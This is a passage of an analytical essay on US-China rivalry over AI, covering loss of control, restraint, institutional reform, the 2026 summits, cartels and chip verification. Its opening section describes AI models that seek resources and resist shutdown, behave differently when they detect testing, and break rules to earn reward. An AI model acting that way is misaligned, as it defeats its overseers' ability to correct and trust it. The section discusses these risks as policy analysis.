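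All these arguments depend on the assumption that the state with the best AI can control it. Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligence might escape control and dominate every state, including the one that built it. It would then matter much less whether the United States or China led.

Developers train AI by rewarding the behaviour they want, but this does not tell them why a model behaves as it does. A model that behaves well in training may have learned a goal that makes it behave quite differently elsewhere. Resources and protection from being switched off would help achieve most goals, so a superintelligence might seek both without being hostile to people or even conscious. Today's models can often tell when they are being tested, and some knowingly break rules to earn a reward. As evidence, Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident that involved OpenAI's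 agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Researchers disagree about how likely a loss of control is. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, 40% saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though some of them may have expected people to stop it from gaining power. The researcher Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that year and found it hard to be very confident either that the danger was large or that there was none.

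Aschenbrenner used this risk to argue for racing, because only a country with a comfortable lead could slow down to make its AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that the leader might not use its lead for safety, and that China might attack before the lead became secure. Racing would also leave less time for safety research and make it harder for the two countries to share the results. If two projects each had an independent 10% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one did would be 19%.

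Which country leads in AI would still matter if people kept control of it, and could affect whether they kept control. A cautious leader might test its AI for longer than a reckless one. But loss of control would harm both countries, so each should want the other's safety research to succeed even if it wants the other's AI industry to fall behind.

### How a leader could show restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that doing so is in its own interest, because even a war it would probably win would be extremely damaging. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep deterrence stable, even when other designs might have been better for winning a war.

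A public promise of restraint would be hard to believe. Once a country could dominate everyone else, the damage to its reputation from breaking the promise might seem trivial. Its leaders could also be replaced, or change their minds once they had so much power. Patell and Guest call these the power-shift and type-shift problems. A government that intended to dominate its rivals could also make the same promise as a restrained one while it waited until it was strong enough to break it.

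Making domination difficult or impossible would be more convincing. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI follows, limit who inside the government can use the most powerful systems, or develop hardware that keeps AI from having certain abilities. Some of these measures need technology that does not yet exist, and a rival would want to check that they worked.

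Partial reassurance may be enough, because a rival would not be certain of the threat. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would then gain it, and a 50% chance that the United States would use that advantage to destroy their state. The overall risk is 12.5%. If American restraint reduced the last figure to 20%, the overall risk would fall to 5%, which might be low enough that an attack would not seem worth the danger.

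Mueller points out that leaving data centres open to attack might reassure a rival that it could still stop a bid for dominance, but would also make an attack more tempting. Resilience creates less of a conflict between reassurance and protection, because spare capacity and backup copies do little to threaten anyone. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend putting resilience ahead of either winning the race or restricting progress. They also want the United States to prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. But private companies own most American data centres and may not want to pay for protection against an attack they consider unlikely.

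## How rank and rules are renegotiated: from post-war settlements to the US-China talks of 2026

A state that wants others to believe in its restraint can write that restraint into an institution, which is harder to abandon than a leader's promise. States have mostly done this after great wars.

### Why winners have limited their own power

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry asked what a state should do when it has just won a great war and is, for a few years, far stronger than any other. It can dominate the others, withdraw, or make a bargain in which it accepts limits on its power and gives weaker states a regular say, and they accept its leadership. Under the bargain, the winner takes less than it could, but it no longer has to enforce every decision with threats, and the rules may continue to serve its interests after its lead has shrunk.

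In 1815 Britain returned many of the colonies it had captured from France and the Netherlands. The victors also promised to meet regularly, and in 1818 they admitted defeated France to these meetings. In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson proposed the League of Nations, but the Senate rejected the treaty that created it and the United States never joined. After 1945 the United States committed itself much further, giving other states votes in the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and, from 1949, tying itself to Western Europe through an alliance.

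Ikenberry explains the difference mainly by the size of the winner's lead and by democracy. A democratic government argues in public and lets allies lobby it, so they can see what it intends. The democracy argument explains 1945 better than 1919, when democracy also allowed the US Senate to reject the bargain.

Randall Schweller, another political scientist, objected that the institutions of 1945 hardly restrained the United States when it cared about the outcome. In August 1971, for instance, it stopped exchanging dollars for gold and did not consult its partners first. The limits seem to have been weak, but Ikenberry's argument requires only that they made domination harder, not impossible.

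A great war creates a moment for bargaining over new rules because it discredits the old institutions and leaves little doubt about who is strongest. A change of rank without a decisive war provides no such moment. If the change came from an AI lead, the old institutions would still be working, and the states that benefit from them could block changes. It would also be less clear who is strongest, since experts can't agree on how large the present AI lead is.

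Expectations about AI could delay a bargain further. A leader that expects to decline has a reason to settle the rules now, but one that expects AI to widen its lead can hope for better terms later. A rival that expects to catch up will also want to wait. Suppose American leaders think they could get 80% of what is in dispute in ten years, and Chinese leaders think they could get 40%. Those shares total 120%, so no division today can satisfy both sides unless their combined losses from waiting would exceed a fifth of what is in dispute.

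### Voting shares and permanent seats

The IMF shows how slowly rules adjust to changes in countries' relative strength. Each member's votes depend mostly on its quota, the sum it commits to the Fund. The American and Chinese output shares below come from He and colleagues, and the others are approximate.

| 2024 | Share of world output, % | Share of IMF votes, % |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26.5 | 16.5 |
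| China | 16.6 | 6.1 |
| Japan | 4 | 6.1 |
| Germany, France and the UK | 10 | 13 |

China's economy overtook Japan's in 2010 and was more than four times as large by 2024, yet China still had very slightly fewer votes than Japan in the International Monetary Fund. In December 2010 the Fund's governors agreed to raise China's share of quotas from about 4% to 6%. The US Congress did not approve the change until December 2015, and it took effect the next month. In those five years China's economy grew by about 80% in dollars. The next increase, agreed in December 2023, was 50% for every member, so it left the shares unchanged.

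The most important decisions need 85% of the votes, so the United States can veto them as long as it keeps more than 15%, and its share is only slightly above that. But its share of votes is smaller than its share of output, so China's extra votes could come largely from Europe and Japan, which means American reluctance is only part of the obstacle.

China also created its own institution, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it proposed in 2013 and opened in January 2016 with Britain, Germany and France among the founders. China holds about a quarter of the votes, which gives it a veto like the one the United States has at the IMF.

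The United Nations Security Council has changed even less. The five permanent members are still the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. An amendment that took effect in 1965 added four temporary seats but no permanent ones. The government in Taiwan held China's seat until 1971, 22 years after it had lost the mainland. India, the world's most populous country, has no permanent seat, and neither do Japan and Germany. A further amendment needs the approval of two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Council, so each of the five can block a change that would dilute its position.

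China has so far tolerated this lag without leaving either institution, so outdated rules do not by themselves cause a crisis. But with AI, relative strength could shift much more during such a lag. The IMF reform took effect 61 months after it was agreed. At the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2024, the record for computing capacity at one data centre would grow about 400-fold in that time. That rate is unlikely to last, but even much slower growth would still outpace diplomacy.

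### Four reasons to expect peaceful change

He and his colleagues distinguish three kinds of transition. A systemic transition changes the distribution of power among the great powers, as the Soviet collapse did. An institutional transition changes the main rules and organisations, as when the United Nations replaced the League. A systems transition changes what sort of body holds authority. Their example is the Peace of Westphalia, which replaced a medieval order of religious hierarchy and empire with sovereign states. AI might eventually cause another systems transition if companies, or AI systems themselves, gained powers that only states have now, but they consider this distant.

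They expect the United States and China to compete over rank and institutions for a long time, using tariffs, sanctions, export controls and sometimes proxy wars. They give four main reasons why this competition should not become a great-power war.

Nuclear deterrence is the most convincing reason to expect that the United States and China will avoid a major war, at least one that reaches their homelands. He and colleagues accept that it leaves room for smaller or accidental conflicts, including one over Taiwan. Past winners built new institutions after a war had destroyed the old ones. If nuclear weapons prevent such a war, the old institutions will probably survive, because nobody has both the interest and the capacity to close them. A long peace could then follow under rules that fit the distribution of power less and less well.

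The second reason is that current weapons favour defenders. Russia's failure to win quickly in Ukraine supports this. But Russia invaded anyway, and defenders also had the advantage in 1914, when many leaders believed the opposite. Defensive technology prevents a war only if the potential attacker recognises the defender's advantage before attacking. It also helps less against a blockade, because the attacker doesn't have to land troops.

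A third reason is that many rising and smaller states avoid joining either side's military alliances, so a quarrel between two states should be less likely to spread as it did in 1914. This applies better to India or Brazil than to Japan, where American bases could draw the country into a war over Taiwan even if its government wanted to stay out.

The last reason, the spread of critical technologies, looks the weakest in late 2026. Older AI models spread quickly and cheaply, but the newest models and the chips needed to run them do not. This spread makes it harder for one state to monopolise the military uses of older AI. It protects much less against a sudden breakthrough at the frontier, which He and colleagues name as the development that could upset their forecast.

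In 2025 the United States moved to leave the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, and its tariffs challenged the basis of world trade rules. China often defended the existing institutions while building others. This differs from power transition theory, which expects the challenger to be the dissatisfied state. A dissatisfied leader may be less dangerous than a dissatisfied challenger because it can leave an arrangement instead of fighting to overturn it, but the arrangement then loses its strongest supporter.

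### What the three summits of 2026 produced

President Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. After the first meeting, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said that the two countries should build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Trump told reporters that they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" on AI and, when asked what kind, said "standard" ones (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi*, 2026). Before the next meeting, Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) pointed out that nobody had signed anything on AI.

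In September, Trump did not sound eager to go further with China on AI. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as wanting to leave the subject "exactly where it is", and KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that he rejects working with Xi on governing AI at all. The two governments still agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with a round in November, and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that none of this amounted to a formal AI agreement.

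On 10 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a planned channel through which each side could quickly warn the other about a serious incident involving one of its AI models. The dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep humans in charge of them (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

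Suppose an American company's AI agent got out of control and broke into the computers of a Chinese power grid. A prompt warning from Washington might keep Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack, but a government that had ordered the break-in could send the same warning. Technical records would make the warning more believable, though they might also reveal how the model worked. A channel for such warnings could therefore do more good if the two sides agreed beforehand on what evidence to send.

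Talking also has limits in Root's game with a shared risk, where mutual cooperation and mutual sabotage are both stable. A country's promise to cooperate doesn't show that it will, because a country that intends sabotage also gains if its rival believes the promise and cooperates. In the numerical example, the country that sabotages gets 2.5 if its rival cooperates and −1 if the rival doesn't.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that AI should have "minimum guardrails". Trump said afterwards that they had not gone into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control.

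Bessent was a little more specific the next day, saying the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). An officer who approves 500 targets in an hour is involved, but is hardly in control with only about seven seconds for each.

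The trade truce came closer to an obligation, because each government has suspended particular measures and its rival would soon notice if it reinstated them. The truce was due to expire in November, but in September the two sides extended it by two months (WPLG's *The Latest* (2026)), to 10 January 2027. A further extension will probably wait until the leaders meet in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

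| Subject | What the two sides announced | The position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI incidents | A warning channel and a dialogue | No public rules for using the channel |
| AI safety | "Minimum guardrails" | No definition |
| Military AI | Human involvement in major operations | No explanation of how it would work |
| Trade | A longer truce and talks on tariff cuts | Truce in force until 10 January |
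| AI chips | No agreement | Each side free to tighten its controls |

The tariff talks cover about $30 billion of goods on each side. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the Board of Trade, which the leaders created after their May meeting, met for the first time on 13 November. The dispute over chips remained unresolved. The latest American restrictions took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and the Chinese government's account of that meeting left out chip controls, rare earths and the truce.

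Several analysts quoted by AsiaOne think Xi gained most. One of them, Kuo Yu-jen of Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University, said Xi had wanted to drag things out and keep talking. China was on course to buy the soybeans it had promised for 2026, but had made only a fraction of the other farm purchases it had promised. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, said China had learned to keep its promises step by step. Moving in steps may be stalling, but it is also a sensible way to trade with a partner one doesn't trust, since either side can stop after a small loss. It works less well for AI, where one step could matter more than all the earlier ones.

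### A cartel instead of a treaty

The US and China would have trouble verifying a binding treaty on AI even if both wanted one. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have studied why states manage to limit some technologies and not others, looking at how easily an inspector can tell military from civilian uses and how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the economy.

Inspectors can easily identify missile silos as military and check them without seeing a rival's other secrets. They could not tell military AI from civilian AI without seeing such secrets, so an inspection limited enough for governments to accept might be too weak to detect violations.

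Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and firms as an alternative. A cartel is attractive because its members could control who gets the most capable AI without first agreeing on which uses are military. The supply chain suits this fairly well because few companies make the best chips, memory and lithography machines. Members would also profit from restricting supply, whereas a disarmament treaty requires states to give something up.

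Nuclear exporters did something similar in 1975, after India had used imported civilian technology to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test. Seven supplier states began to coordinate what they would sell. They included the United States and the Soviet Union, which were rivals but shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

Every member of a cartel is tempted to cheat. Suppose each member earns 10 a year while the cartel holds, and one that cheats earns 25 in the first year and 4 a year after the cartel collapses. A member then does better to stay in if it values next year's income at 71% or more of this year's. But if cheating brought a lasting lead worth 12 a year, a member would do better to cheat however much it valued future income. An AI cartel would therefore be most fragile if its members believed that recursive self-improvement would give a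 cheat such a lead.

Membership would be an even harder question. Beijing would see a cartel without China as another attempt to keep it behind. Including China would require Washington to share control of a supply chain it now uses against China, and Chinese companies would have to stop publishing the weights of their best models. States outside the cartel would also have good reason to resent it, just as India spent decades objecting to nuclear rules that fixed its place in the second rank.

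### Checking the chips

Hardware could ease Vaynman and Volpe's problem if inspectors could learn how much computing someone had done without seeing what it was for. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme for large training runs:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps enough records of the training run to show inspectors how it produced those weights.
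3. Inspectors track chips from the factory, so that nobody can collect a large number in secret.

Inspectors would need to examine only a small number of chips. If 5% of the chips in a declared data centre did not comply with the rules, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁵⁹).

Other proposals would check a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Beijing would take at least 30 milliseconds. A faster reply would prove that the chip was closer, unless someone had extracted its secret key and was using it nearer the server.

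These methods work much better for declared chips than for hidden ones. China already has a large but uncertain number of smuggled chips, and Huawei makes others that no American system tracks. A serious agreement would have to start with a count that both sides believed, and would need inspectors at SMIC's factories as well as TSMC's.

Better training methods would also weaken any limit over time. If the computing needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a hidden project could reach that capability after three years with 1/27 of the chips. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites or accept that they could only delay the capability's spread.

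Neither government would readily trust a monitoring device that the other had designed. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "back doors" in its H20 chip, which the company denied building. A device that the two countries designed together and could both take apart would be more acceptable, but would take years to develop. They could start now without committing to a treaty, and would have a device to use if they later wanted one.

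### The choices of other states

According to Epoch AI's April 2025 figures, countries other than the United States and China together had about 10% of the world's AI computing capacity, so full independence at the frontier is out of reach for most of them. A state can still seek strategic autonomy, which means keeping enough capacity and enough suppliers that no single supplier can dictate to it. In 2024 India approved a national AI programme worth about $1.25 billion over five years. Microsoft's AI spending in 2025 alone was more than sixty times as much, but India does not need to match that spending to run models in its own languages or keep its public services working during a dispute.

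The United Arab Emirates aligned with one supplier, the United States. G42, its main AI company, removed Chinese equipment to reassure Washington, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The Emirates gained access to better chips but gave up some freedom to play the United States and China against each other.

A country can appear successful at first while depending on others. Malaysia attracted large data centres, but foreign companies own much of the equipment and rent it to foreign customers. The American rule of November 2026 can stop new chips from arriving even if Malaysia's government wants them. Alignment with the United States doesn't guarantee a supply of chips either. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put 18 partners in its most favoured group but would have limited chip sales to Poland, a NATO ally, and to Israel.

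A state can reduce its dependence by combining suppliers, for instance by running freely published Chinese models on American chips. China cannot take back a model that someone has already downloaded, and the chips keep working if sales stop. This protects the state's existing services but not its access to the next generation of models and chips.

If many states keep such options open, they could make the order more stable. The two leaders would have to offer them better terms, and He and colleagues expect these states to demand concessions in return for support. This could have some of the same effect as Ikenberry's post-war bargain, because a leader that wanted partners would have to limit how it used its power over them. But this depends on states being able to switch. If each great power insists that its customers exclude the other's technology, the same competition divides the world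 into two blocs with separate chips, models and safety standards. He and colleagues warn that in a divided world nobody may provide what everyone needs, such as a shared response to a dangerous model.

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have more influence than their size suggests, since neither a cartel nor chip tracking could work without them. They could ask for a formal say in how Washington uses the supply chain, much as the Western Europeans got one in NATO in 1949. Their need for American protection weakens their bargaining position, particularly Taiwan's.

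He and colleagues think a peaceful but competitive coexistence between two leading powers is the most realistic outcome. They also describe a more ambitious possibility, which they call adaptable concerts, in which great and regional powers manage problems together in groups that vary by problem. These concerts could come to include only the strongest powers. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held the first summit of their three countries and issued a joint peace declaration that analysts called vague. India, Japan and the Europeans had no part in it.

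Such a club might not stay representative for long. He and colleagues expect India, Brazil and Indonesia to narrow the economic gap by 2050, citing a 2017 projection that does not account for recent advances in AI. If the projection is roughly right, any rules that Washington and Beijing negotiate alone in the next few years will need other states' consent within a generation.
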